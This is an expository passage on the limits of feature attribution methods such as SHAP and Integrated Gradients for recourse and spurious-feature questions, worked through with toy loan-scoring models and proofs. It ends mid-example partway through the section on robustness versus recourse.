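### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues start from what the user wants to find out, since they consider "understanding a model" undefined until someone names a concrete task. Their examples include finding out how income affects the predicted probability that a borrower defaults, and whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both depend on what the model does when one feature changes. For an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta>0$, the question is therefore how the output behaves as feature $j$ moves between $x_j-\delta$ and $x_j+\delta$. This question has a right answer that anyone who can run the model can check, whereas people can argue about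 whether a feature "mattered".

The theorem uses a hypothesis test to measure how well an attribution can be used to answer questions about a model. The null hypothesis is a claim about the model's behaviour on the interval, such as that the output stays constant. The alternative is a rival claim, such as that the output varies by at least $\varepsilon$. A test $h$ is any rule that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null. For example, the rule "reject if the attribution of savings exceeds 0.1" always returns 0 or 1. A test can use the whole attribution vector, and can be arbitrarily complicated, but it has no access to the model itself.

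Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null when the null is true. Sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over models. If $\mathcal F_0$ is the set of models that satisfy the null and $\mathcal F_1$ the set that satisfy the alternative, then

$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\phi(f)).$$

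A perfect test has sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the null with a fixed probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$. In the theorem, "random guessing" means any test whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they do here. This includes always rejecting the null, which has sensitivity 1 and specificity 0.

The worst case is a harsh standard. The definitions include no probability distribution over models, so a test that is always wrong about one model in $\mathcal F_1$ has a sensitivity of 0, even if it is right about nearly every other model. The next section discusses whether the result holds for the models that people actually train.

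### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the attribution method to be complete and linear. Completeness here means that the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's average output over a baseline distribution, rather than its output at a single baseline. Linearity is the narrow property defined earlier, which applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions.

The theorem also requires the baseline to put some weight outside the interval from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$, and it requires a sufficiently rich class of possible models. For any behaviour the two hypotheses describe on the interval, the class must contain piecewise linear functions that behave that way there and bend as needed elsewhere. Networks of ReLU units can represent such functions, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes the required classes in its abstract as only "moderately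 rich".

Under these conditions, every test satisfies

$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h).$$

An auditor who wants to catch each harmful model with probability at least 0.9 must therefore accept a false alarm probability of at least 0.9 for some harmless model. She would get the same trade-off by ignoring the attributions and flagging models at random with probability 0.9.

Bilodeau and colleagues begin their proof of this inequality by showing more generally that, for complete and linear methods, a model's behaviour near $x$ and its attribution at $x$ can be set independently. Neither can be inferred from the other, because two models can have identical attributions at $x$ and opposite behaviour nearby, or behave identically near $x$ and have attributions that are arbitrarily far apart.

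### The proof

Suppose the model uses only feature $j$, so that $f(x)=g(x_j)$. This is a sum of one-feature functions in which all the others are zero. By linearity, the attribution of feature $j$ is the one $g$ would get as a model with a single input. Such a model has only one attribution, and completeness says what the attributions must add up to, so

$$\phi_j(f)=g(x_j)-\mathbb E[g(X_j)],$$

where $X$ follows the baseline distribution. The other features get 0 by the same reasoning, applied to the zero function. Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach the same formula for a single baseline from completeness and the dummy property, so it doesn't hinge on how one words linearity.

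The formula contains the output at $x_j$ and an average over the baseline, but nothing about the slope at $x_j$, or about what happens just to either side of it. This leaves room to change the attribution without touching the behaviour near $x$. Take the function

$$b(z)=\max(0,\;|z-x_j|-\delta),$$

which is 0 on the whole interval and grows outside it. Two ReLU units are enough to build it. Adding $t$ times $b$ to $g$ leaves the model as it was on the interval, for any number $t$, but changes the attribution to

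$$g(x_j)-\mathbb E[g(X_j)]-t\,\mathbb E[b(X_j)].$$

Because the baseline puts weight outside the interval, $\mathbb E[b(X_j)]$ is greater than zero, and a suitable $t$ produces any attribution at all.

We can choose one function that satisfies the null on the interval and one that satisfies the alternative, then change each outside the interval until both have the same attribution. The test receives the same vector in both cases, so it rejects the null with the same probability $p$. The first function limits the test's specificity to at most $1-p$, and the second limits its sensitivity to at most $p$. Their sum is therefore at most 1, as the theorem states.

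The argument also applies to some incomplete methods. It uses completeness only to get the formula for one-feature models, and these methods give the same formula. Occlusion with a single baseline does so because resetting the only active feature changes the output from $g(x_j)$ to $g(x_j')$. LIME, in the version worked out earlier, does so because a one-feature model is exactly linear in the on/off switches. Neither method is complete on the loan score, but switching to one of them does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

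### Four scores that depend only on savings

For example, let $z$ be an applicant's savings. The applicant has $z=1$, the baseline is $z=0$ and $\delta=0.2$, so the question concerns savings between 0.8 and 1.2. The baseline lies below this interval, so the construction needs only one bend, at $z=0.8$.

The *straight* score is simply $z$. The *peaked* score is $2-z$ near the applicant, and bends so as to reach 0 when savings are 0:

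$$2-z-2.5\,\max(0,\,0.8-z).$$

The peaked score climbs from 0 to 1.2 at $z=0.8$, then falls. Both scores equal 1 for the applicant and 0 at the baseline, so every complete and linear method gives savings an attribution of 1 for both scores. But adding 0.2 to her savings would raise her straight score to 1.2 and lower her peaked score to 0.8.

The *V-shaped* score is $z+1.25\max(0,0.8-z)$. It equals $z$ near the applicant, like the straight score, but it starts at 1 for someone with no savings and falls to 0.8 before it rises. Its attribution is $1-1=0$. Another score, the *capped* score $1-1.25\max(0,0.8-z)$, is useful for the watermark question. It rises from 0 to 1 and stays there.

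| Score | With savings 0 | With savings 1 | With savings 1.2 | Attribution of savings | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Peaked | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| V-shaped | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Capped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients shows how information about the slope near the applicant is lost. Between 0 and 1, the peaked score has a slope of 1.5 for the first 0.8 of the distance and −1 for the last 0.2. The method multiplies each slope by its distance and adds the results, which gives $1.2-0.2=1$. The stretch near the applicant contributes to the total, but the rest of the path can outweigh it, and the total doesn't show how much each part contributed.

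Even if a lender disclosed the applicant's score and the baseline score along with the attribution, the applicant still couldn't tell whether more savings would help her, because the straight, peaked and capped scores agree on all three numbers.

These scores also look ordinary. Each has a single kink and no slope steeper than 1.5, and a lender might well want a score that rewards savings up to a point and then levels off. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as assuming complex functions with many piecewise linear parts, and contrasts it with its own impossibility result for very simple functions of one group of correlated features. The theorem does assume a class of models that includes complicated ones, but the models that make the attributions fail here are simple.

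### When the assumptions fail

If the baseline lies inside the interval, the behaviour near $x$ affects the attribution. For example, if the baseline is someone whose savings are 0.9, the applicant's attribution is 0.1 for the straight score and −0.1 for the peaked one. The sign alone distinguishes a score that rises throughout the interval from one that falls throughout it.

This happens more often than one might expect, because the condition applies to each feature separately. It fails for every nearly black pixel when the baseline is an all-black image, and for every feature on which this applicant is close to average when the baseline is the average applicant. The theorem makes no claim about those features.

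A baseline distribution spread over the population usually puts weight outside the interval. Suppose savings in the population are uniform between 0 and 2. An applicant with savings of 1 is average, and both $z$ and $2-z$ give her an attribution of 0. This happens without any bend in the model, because the attribution for any model linear in savings is the slope times her distance from the average, which is zero.

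The assumption is less realistic in practice when nearly all the baseline weight lies inside the interval. If only 1% lies outside, changing the attribution by 1 requires changing the model's average output outside the interval by 100. The theorem still holds because it doesn't limit how steep a model can be, but it would be odd for a trained credit-scoring model to behave this way.

The theorem also depends on the condition on the model class. For a linear model, the attribution is $w_j(x_j-x_j')$, so a user who knows the model is linear can divide by $x_j-x_j'$ to recover the slope exactly. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of slopes, so they don't meet the condition as stated, but the argument still works with a step outside the interval in place of a bend.

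A lender might instead require that the score never fall as savings rise. This rules out the peaked score, so the applicant would know from the constraint, rather than from the attribution, that more savings can't hurt her. But the straight and capped scores both satisfy the constraint and both have an attribution of 1, so she still couldn't tell whether more savings would help.

### Recourse and spurious features

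Recourse is a change within a person's reach that would improve the decision about them. Bilodeau and colleagues define the recourse task as telling whether the model's output increases or decreases with a feature near the applicant's value. The theorem applies directly, with "decreasing on the interval" as the null hypothesis and "increasing on the interval" as the alternative. Many people would read a positive attribution for savings as advice to keep saving, which is bad advice for the peaked score.

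The opposite error is just as easy to construct. If the V-shaped score's starting value is 2 instead of 1, and its bend is 2.5 instead of 1.25, the attribution of savings becomes −1. An applicant might conclude that her savings are lowering her score, even though increasing them by 0.2 would raise it by 0.2.

A spurious feature is one that the model should not rely on, such as a watermark that appears in most training pictures of one class. Here the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant as the feature varies near its actual value, and the alternative is that the output varies by at least $\varepsilon$. People often infer from a near-zero attribution that the model doesn't use the feature near this input, and therefore that small changes to the feature would not affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this inference fails for ReLU networks. If $z$ is the brightness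 of the watermark, the V-shaped score is a counterexample, because the attribution to $z$ is 0 although the output varies by 0.4 across the interval.

The capped score fails in the opposite way. Its attribution is 1, but small changes to the watermark don't affect the output. That may not reassure an auditor, since erasing the watermark completely would take the output from 1 to 0. The attribution correctly measures the effect of erasing the watermark, but is misleading when used to predict the effect of small changes. An auditor who cares about both effects needs to test them separately.

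In either task, the restriction applies only to someone who reasons from the attribution alone. Someone who runs the model with savings at 0.8 and 1.2 can tell apart all the scores in the table except the straight and V-shaped ones, which are identical over that range.

### The gradient is better, but only very close to the input

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient, which is linear but not complete. The gradient gives the right answer for all four scores: it is positive for the straight and V-shaped scores, negative for the peaked one and zero for the capped one. For a one-feature model, the gradient depends only on the model's behavior immediately around $x$, so bends elsewhere don't change it.

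This advantage holds only in a small enough interval. If a model has a continuous, positive slope at $x$, it rises throughout some interval around $x$, but the width of that interval depends on the model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the gradient is easy to compute but provides only very local information. A user usually wants to know the effect of a particular change, such as saving another 0.2, under whatever model the lender uses.

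If $\delta$ is fixed first, the gradient can mislead her as badly as the Shapley value. Take a score that rises with slope 1 until savings reach 1.05 and then falls with slope −1. It has the same gradient at 1 as the straight score, but by 1.2 it has dropped to 0.9, while the straight score has risen. She therefore can't tell from the gradient whether the score at 1.2 is higher or lower than at 1, and the last step of the proof applies unchanged. The same problem arises in testing for spurious features, because a model that is constant up to 1.1 and steep afterwards has a gradient of 0 at 1.

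For a fixed smooth model with a nonzero slope, the sign of the gradient becomes reliable once $\delta$ is small enough. Shrinking the interval does not make complete and linear methods more reliable, because the baseline still has weight outside the interval and the attribution can still take any value.

### Two misreadings

The theorem limits what a user can conclude from an attribution method that is both complete and linear. Readers who know impossibility theorems from voting theory may expect it to rule out such methods, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and the theorem would be vacuous if no method did. Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise summarise it as the result that, under very general assumptions, a large positive attribution doesn't show that the feature is important for the prediction.

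The marginal version of SHAP, which draws the missing features from the baseline independently of the known ones, is linear. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions $f_j$, adding feature $j$ changes the expected output by $f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)]$ regardless of the order in which features are added, so this change is its Shapley value. The conditional version can break linearity because it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use.

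A real contradiction in a common definition of completeness may add to the confusion. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that papers often require completeness to hold for every baseline, and they show that dropping the reference to a particular baseline leads to a contradiction. An attribution vector has only one sum, which can equal $f(x)-f(x')$ for every $x'$ only if the model is constant. Fixing the baseline removes the contradiction.

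SHAP values still carry some information, and it is also a misreading to take the theorem as denying this. For a one-feature model, the SHAP value is exactly the difference between this prediction and the average one. One can even learn how the model behaves near $x$ by computing the attribution at more than one input. For the peaked score, the attribution of savings is 1 at $z=1$ and 0.8 at $z=1.2$, so the score must be lower at $z=1.2$. This is a roundabout way of running the model twice, but it shows that the theorem is about one attribution at one input.

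With SHAP values at enough inputs, one can even prove that a model doesn't use a feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) study the common practice of dropping a feature if its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset is small. They first show that this practice is unsound for marginal SHAP. In their counterexample, which they found with a linear program, the data lie on a ring, and a feature has a SHAP value of 0 at every point of the ring although the model's output there depends on it.

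A version with three kinds of applicant is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of people with savings of 1 and no guarantor, people with savings of 2 and no guarantor, and people with a guarantor and no savings. The lender's model gives these scores:

| | Savings 0 | Savings 1 | Savings 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 0 (no such applicant) | −1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 5 (no such applicant) | −5 (no such applicant) |

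For an applicant with savings of 1 and no guarantor, adding savings first moves the expected score from the overall average of 0 to $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(5)=1$, a contribution of 1. Adding savings second moves it from 0, the average without a guarantor, to −1, a contribution of −1. The SHAP value of savings is the average of these two contributions, 0. For savings of 2 the signs are reversed, and for the third kind of applicant both contributions are 0. So savings have a SHAP value of 0 for everyone in the data, even though two applicants without a guarantor get different scores if one has savings of 1 and the other has savings of 2.

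The model's use of savings shows only in combinations of feature values that no applicant has, so the remedy is to check those combinations as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all the combinations formed by varying each feature independently over its own values. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero on the whole extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature anywhere on that support. In the example, the extended support includes someone with savings of 1 and a guarantor, for whom the SHAP value of savings is 3.

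The proof splits the SHAP value of feature $i$ into two parts, $A_if-B_if$. Here $A_if$ is a weighted average of the expected outputs when feature $i$ is known, and $B_if$ is the same average when it is unknown, so $B_if$ never depends on feature $i$. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, $A_if$ equals $B_if$ and so can't depend on feature $i$ either. The hard part, which uses some new algebra, is to show that $A_i$ maps only the zero function to zero. $A_i$ also maps functions that don't use feature $i$ to functions that don't use it. When each feature has finitely many values, these two facts mean that $A_i$ maps the set of functions that don't use feature $i$ one-to-one onto itself, so it can't map any other function into that set. Since $A_if$ is in the set, $f$ must be too, which means that $f$ doesn't use feature $i$.

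This doesn't contradict the guessing theorem, because the SHAP values here are taken at every point of the extended support instead of at one input. For example, the V-shaped score has an attribution of 0 at $z=1$ but −0.2 at $z=0.8$.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the result from zero to small SHAP values. If a feature's SHAP values are computed over the extended distribution, and their average absolute value over that distribution is small, then dropping the feature changes the model's output little. They prove a similar guarantee for KernelSHAP, the usual sampling algorithm, which holds even if the algorithm approximates the true SHAP values badly. The fix takes a few lines of code to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values. Shuffling breaks the links between features and adds combinations missing from the original data.

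## What the guessing theorem means for trained models

The guessing theorem describes the worst model in a class, and a trained model may not be that model. A real lender's score might have none of the bends that made the peaked and V-shaped scores misleading, in which case an applicant could treat her attribution as advice without harm. How often this happens is partly an empirical question.

### The experiments

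Bilodeau and colleagues ran their own tests on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset, took 20 test examples, and checked whether they could use attributions to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions from the previous section. They got each answer by comparing an attribution with a threshold. In the recourse task, for instance, an attribution above the threshold counts as the answer "the output rises with this feature". Each of the 40 thresholds they used gives a sensitivity and a specificity, and together these trace out a ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity. Random guessing gives the diagonal of this plot.

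The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay close to the diagonal almost everywhere. On the tabular data the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better. On images every method was near chance, including the gradient, which the theorem doesn't cover. This is less surprising given the erratic slopes that Smilkov and colleagues found in image networks.

Nobody designed these networks to mislead, so the failure also occurs outside contrived models. But part of the recourse result may come from reading SHAP values with a fixed threshold. Suppose savings $z$ in the population are uniform between 0 and 2, and one lender scores people by $z$ and another by $-z$. The SHAP values are $z-1$ under the first lender and $1-z$ under the second. Both are spread evenly between −1 and 1 across the population, so any threshold gives the answer "rising" equally often for the two lenders, and the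 ROC curve is the diagonal. Yet these models are linear, so dividing each SHAP value by $z-1$, the applicant's signed distance from the average, would recover the slope. A fixed threshold ignores that distance. The theorem is stronger than the experiments here, because it covers every rule for reading an attribution, including rules that use the applicant's position.

This explanation doesn't work for the spurious-feature task. In a linear model, features with larger weights tend to get attributions with larger absolute values, so a threshold on the absolute value should beat guessing. Curves near the diagonal on that task are better evidence that the networks' behaviour away from the input is affecting the attributions much more than their behaviour near it.

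The results are also getting old. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* first appeared in December 2022 and was revised in January 2024 to accompany its publication in PNAS. Its experiments use only neural networks, although tree ensembles are a common choice for tabular data, and nobody seems to have rerun them on tree ensembles or newer models. The closest test is a simulation in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025), which compares TreeSHAP (the version of SHAP for tree models) with the paper's own method. The simulated data come from a known rule, so the combinations of features that matter for each test point are also known. TreeSHAP failed to identify the combinations that mattered for the particular point. The comparison ignored signs, because SHAP values can't recover the sign of a feature within an interaction.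 Unlike the 2022 experiments, the simulation tests whether an explanation recovers the rule behind the data rather than how the forest responds to a small change. The data also came from the kind of rule that the paper's own method assumes.

### A failure rate for a simple family

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* tries to go beyond the worst case by counting errors. Its Proposition 3.10 states that, for the one-feature models $f(x)=a\cdot x^n-x$, a complete and linear attribution has a different sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

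A version with $n=2$ is easy to check. Put the applicant at $x=1$ and let $a$ be equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. The slope is $2a-1$, so the score rises whenever $a$ exceeds 1/2. If the baseline distribution has mean zero, the attribution is

$$a-1-a\,\mathbb E[X^2],$$

which is negative whenever $a$ is below 1. For $a$ between 1/2 and 1, the score is rising and the attribution is negative, and this range alone makes up a quarter of the cases.

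The proof of the proposition omits the baseline's mean from the attribution, which is valid only when that mean is zero. Without this condition, the proposition is false. If all the baseline weight is at $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$, still with $n=2$, the attribution in the example becomes $0.25a-0.134$. This turns positive at $a\approx0.536$, almost exactly where the slope does, so the attribution has the wrong sign less than 2% of the time.

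The condition often holds in practice because many people standardise their features to mean 0 and variance 1 before training. With the population as the baseline, $\mathbb E[X^2]$ is then 1 and the attribution is −1 for every value of $a$. The sign is wrong in three quarters of the cases. This shows that the failures needn't be rare or depend on sharp kinks, but it doesn't give an error rate for trained models, since real models such as credit scores aren't drawn from this family.

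### Which models escape

The guessing theorem does not apply to linear models if the user divides each attribution by the input's difference from its baseline, which gives the model's slope in that input. The sign of the attribution alone is not enough. If a linear score rewards savings, someone with below-average savings gets a negative attribution for them, although saving more would raise her score. Logistic regression counts as linear if the attribution explains the log-odds. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains the log-odds of a logistic classifier, and it also explains a neural network. The classifier's 32,768 inputs come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity as a large set of features. The theorem does not apply to the classifier, because its slope in each input is constant, but it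 does apply to the neural network.

The theorem also applies to additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, if those functions can bend freely. This holds even though additive models have no interactions to complicate the attribution. The peaked score and the V-shaped score each use a single feature, so they are already additive, and so is the counterexample in the appendix of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

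Attribution works better for a feature with only two values. Suppose a score adds 3 points for having a guarantor, whatever else is true of the applicant, and the baseline is someone without one. An applicant with a guarantor gets an attribution of 3 for it, and losing the guarantor would lower her score by exactly 3. The attribution leaves out no nearby behaviour, because the feature can only change to its baseline value. If the baseline is instead a population in which 40% have no guarantor, the attribution shrinks to $0.4\times3=1.2$ but still has the right sign.

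This no longer holds once features interact. Suppose the score is 0 with neither a guarantor nor collateral, 3 with only a guarantor, 4 with only collateral, and 3 with both. For an applicant who has both, the guarantor contributes 3 if added first and −1 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. She would conclude that the guarantor helps her, yet dropping the guarantor would raise her score from 3 to 4. Occlusion gives −1, which correctly describes the guarantor's effect when she keeps her collateral.

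A newer result covers more complicated classes and doesn't depend on completeness or linearity. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with a user who knows that the model belongs to some class and gives a certain prediction at $x$. An explanation rules out some of the models that fit this knowledge, and it is called informative if the models that are left form a less complex set. Complexity here is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best model in the set can match random labels of +1 and −1 on randomly drawn inputs.

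If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient together determine it exactly, so the gradient is informative. This changes if the model can have tiny wiggles. The score $z+0.01\sin(300z)$ never differs from $z$ by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −2 and 4, so the slope at one point gives almost no information about the score as a whole. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative for this kind of class, nor for differentiable functions in general. Given any model and a finite sample of other inputs, one can bend the model in a very small region around $x$ to give it the required gradient without changing its output on the sample. The models consistent with the gradient can therefore match random labels as well as the full class could.

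Their result for SHAP concerns decision trees, which the 2022 experiments left out. SHAP is not informative for trees of unrestricted depth, but it is informative if the user knows the tree is shallow. Roughly, a deep tree can put a tiny box around each sampled point and output anything there, and SHAP values average over so much of the input space that the boxes barely affect them.

Günther and colleagues say that current explanations are meaningless unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability around the input. Their definition doesn't support a claim that strong. It measures informativeness by what an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour over the whole input distribution, so a gradient that correctly tells an applicant which way her score is moving counts as uninformative if it reveals nothing about how the model scores people very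 different from her. The positive results are also weak, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. The practical suggestion seems right. A lender can make an explanation more informative by disclosing that the score comes from a tree of depth three, or that no small change to the input can move the score by more than a stated amount.

### The reply that SHAP answers another question

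Defenders of SHAP can object that the theorem tests it on a task it was not designed for. A SHAP value compares a prediction with predictions at the baseline, and its definition does not involve small changes to the input.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the fullest published version of this reply. It distinguishes the height of a function from its slope. For an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value, measured from the average. Enouen and Liu call tests that treat it like a gradient "ill-posed". Someone who wants the sensitivity should instead look at the slope of the SHAP value as the feature changes. For an additive model, this equals the slope of the model itself, which is why SHAP values at two levels of savings were enough to reveal the peaked score.

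They make the same point about a value of zero. For the model $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 at $x_1=1/4$, even though the model uses $x_1$. To find out whether a feature matters overall, they recommend looking at the variance of its SHAP value across inputs, which is 1/2 here.

The reply correctly describes what SHAP computes, but it is weaker as an objection to the theorem, because anyone who makes it accepts the conclusion that an applicant can't learn from one SHAP value what a small change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues chose their tasks because people want answers to them. The reply fits well with Sarpong and Commey's demand that authors state their assumptions, although their survey wrongly presents the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

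Enouen and Liu think that interactions are the real limit of SHAP. They prove that SHAP succeeds on every hypothesis test within a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. This seems to directly contradict the guessing theorem, whose counterexamples have no interactions.

In the guessing theorem, the user gets one attribution vector at one input, whereas in the version that Enouen and Liu prove in their appendix, she gets what they call the SHAP trace, which contains the SHAP values at every input that differs from hers in a single feature. From the whole trace, she can see where the peaked score starts to fall.

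They advise training an additive model on the same data. If it matches the black box's accuracy, SHAP is generally trustworthy on that dataset. If it falls well short, as it did in their experiments on classifying photographs of birds, users should be wary. The check is easy and worth doing, but it detects only interactions. If a lender's score peaks at some level of savings, the lender's model would still pass, because an additive model can reproduce the peak, and the applicant's single SHAP value would be as useless for recourse as before.

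### Asking the model directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proposes skipping the attribution and evaluating the model on altered inputs instead. Theorem 5.1 gives the number of evaluations this takes.

If we subtract the applicant's current score from the model's output, any result above 0 is an improvement. We then consider a box around her in which each of $n$ features can vary over a total width of $\delta$ (in the previous section $\delta$ was half the width). The null hypothesis is that no point in the box gives an output above 0, and the alternative is that some point gives an output of at least $\varepsilon$. The test in the paper's appendix evaluates the model at random points in the box and rejects the null if any output is above 0. It never rejects a true null, so its specificity is 1.

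To bound the sensitivity, the theorem needs a Lipschitz condition, which here says that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any one feature. Without such a limit an improvement could hide in an arbitrarily narrow spike, and no finite number of evaluations would be enough. With it, a point that reaches $\varepsilon$ has positive outputs all around it, up to a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ in every feature. A random point lands in that region with probability $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^n$, so $k$ evaluations find the improvement with probability at least

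$$1-\Bigl(1-\bigl(\tfrac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\bigr)^n\Bigr)^k.$$

For one feature, with $L=1$, a width of $\delta=0.05$ and an improvement of $\varepsilon=0.01$, each evaluation succeeds with probability 0.4, and at least one of five succeeds with probability $1-0.6^5\approx0.92$. For ten features, the probability per evaluation drops to $0.4^{10}$, about one in 9,500, which is why the paper gives a figure of about 20,000 evaluations. That many evaluations give a sensitivity of 88%, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

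The formula doesn't cover the case where the best point lies at a corner of the box. This case is not unusual, since a score that rises in every feature is highest at a corner. Only half of the surrounding region's width along each feature then lies inside the box, so the probability per evaluation is $(\varepsilon/(L\delta))^n$. With this probability, one feature needs 11 evaluations and ten features need about 22.5 million.

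Random sampling is an inefficient way to search a box, though. With one feature, every point of the interval is within 0.0084 of one of three evenly spaced evaluations, so they will detect an improvement of 0.01 anywhere in the interval. A grid with three values per feature guarantees the same for more features.

| Features changing together | Random, peak well inside the box (90%) | Random, peak at a corner (90%) | Grid (certain) |
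|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22.5 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 209 million | about 220 trillion | about 3.5 billion |

Every column grows exponentially with the number of features, and the appendix proves a lower bound showing that better tests can't avoid this. Suppose a score is flat except for one spike of height 0.01. The Lipschitz condition lets the spike be as narrow as 0.02 in each feature, so two such spikes fit side by side in each direction. That gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ separate possible locations for ten features and over a million for twenty. Each evaluation checks at most one location, so a test that never raises a false alarm needs over 900 evaluations to find the spike 90% of the time with ten features, and over 900,000 with twenty.

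The number of evaluations grows exponentially because the question covers joint changes. An applicant who wants to know about ten features one at a time needs only 30 evaluations under the same assumptions. Computing exact Baseline Shapley values for ten features takes 1,024 evaluations, one for each subset, so a lender with enough compute for the attribution can easily test the features directly. These one-at-a-time tests won't reveal changes that help only in combination.

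The Lipschitz constant is a more serious obstacle. The applicant doesn't know it, and tree ensembles don't have one, because their output jumps. For a single feature, a lender with access to the trees can avoid this problem by listing the thresholds at which the trees split on that feature and evaluating the model once between each neighbouring pair.

Images have thousands of pixels, so searching over joint changes to them is infeasible, but one can still test a property that means something to people. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) compares three classifiers of cats and dogs. One is unbiased, another was trained only on dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats, and the third had the opposite bias. The method gradually changes the fur colour in a picture of a cat and records the classifier's output for "cat" as the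 colour changes. It then averages the size of the slope and compares this average with those from 10,000 random shufflings of the same outputs, which show how large a slope chance alone would produce. This reduces the spurious-feature question to a single dimension, but one must already suspect fur colour and be able to change it without changing anything else.

A correct answer about the model may still be useless to an applicant seeking recourse. A query can establish that someone with her record and twice her savings would get the loan, but not whether she could save that much. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) tested recourse methods for gradient-boosted trees on five tabular datasets. When recommendations were limited to changes that people could feasibly make, every method lost 40 to 60% of its validity, and the ranking of the methods reversed.

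## Why an attribution cannot always be both robust and a guide to recourse

Running the model on altered inputs can find a change that improves an applicant's outcome, but it can also give two almost identical applicants opposite advice. Many researchers consider this a defect and want attributions to be robust, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the attribution. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no attribution method can both be robust and point everyone who could improve their outcome towards a change that would do it.

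The theorem on robustness and recourse covers every method that returns one vector per input, whether or not the method is complete and linear. It guarantees only that each method fails somewhere, whereas the guessing theorem shows that a complete and linear attribution can mislead at any input.

### Recourse as a direction

Suppose a user with features $x$ could change them to $y$. A utility function $u(x,y)$ measures what the change is worth to her, and she is satisfied if $u(x,y)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. For example, suppose a lender approves every applicant whose credit score $f$ is at least 0. An applicant who only wants the loan has $u(x,y)=f(y)$ and $\tau=0$. An applicant who wants a better score has $u(x,y)=f(y)-f(x)$, and $\tau$ is the gain she needs.

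Her reachable set $A(x)$ contains the inputs within a distance $\delta$ of $x$ that also satisfy her other constraints. The distance limit rules out unrealistic changes, such as her income doubling in a few months. The other constraints can fix her age or limit her to changing a few features at a time.

An attribution $\phi$ is **recourse sensitive** if, whenever the reachable set contains an input that is good enough, there is some $\alpha>0$ for which

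$$x+\alpha\,\phi(x)\in A(x)\quad\text{and}\quad u\bigl(x,\;x+\alpha\,\phi(x)\bigr)\ge\tau.$$

Under this definition, an attribution guides recourse if the user can get what she wants by moving the right distance in its direction. Fokkema and colleagues deliberately made the definition lenient. The vector's length doesn't matter, any direction that works is allowed, and the attribution can be anything when no reachable input is good enough. It can also be zero if the user is already satisfied.

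Under the definition, a positive number is advice to increase the feature, which is not what a SHAP value measures. This doesn't weaken the theorem, which is about whether any vector could be both robust and a guide to recourse.

The theorem's only robustness requirement is that $\phi$ be continuous. Researchers often require a fixed limit on how fast the attribution can change, which is stricter. Any attribution that meets this stricter requirement is also continuous, so the impossibility applies to it too.

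### The theorem and its simplest case

Under three mild conditions, the theorem guarantees that for any reach $\delta>0$ and any threshold $\tau$ there is a continuous model $f$ for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous. First, the utility must depend on $x$ and $y$ only through the scores $f(x)$ and $f(y)$. Second, there must be two scores $z_1$ and $z_2$ such that going from $z_1$ to $z_2$ satisfies the user but staying at $z_1$ doesn't. Third, the input space must contain a straight segment longer than $\delta$ along which the user is free to move.

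The parabola $f(x)=x^2$ is such a model. Suppose the user can change $x$ by at most 1 and needs to raise the score by 0.5. Moving right by 1 changes the score by $(x+1)^2-x^2=1+2x$, and moving left by 1 changes it by $1-2x$.

| Starting point | Change from moving 1 to the left | Change from moving 1 to the right | What works |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0 | left |
| −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | either |
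| 0 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | either |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | right |

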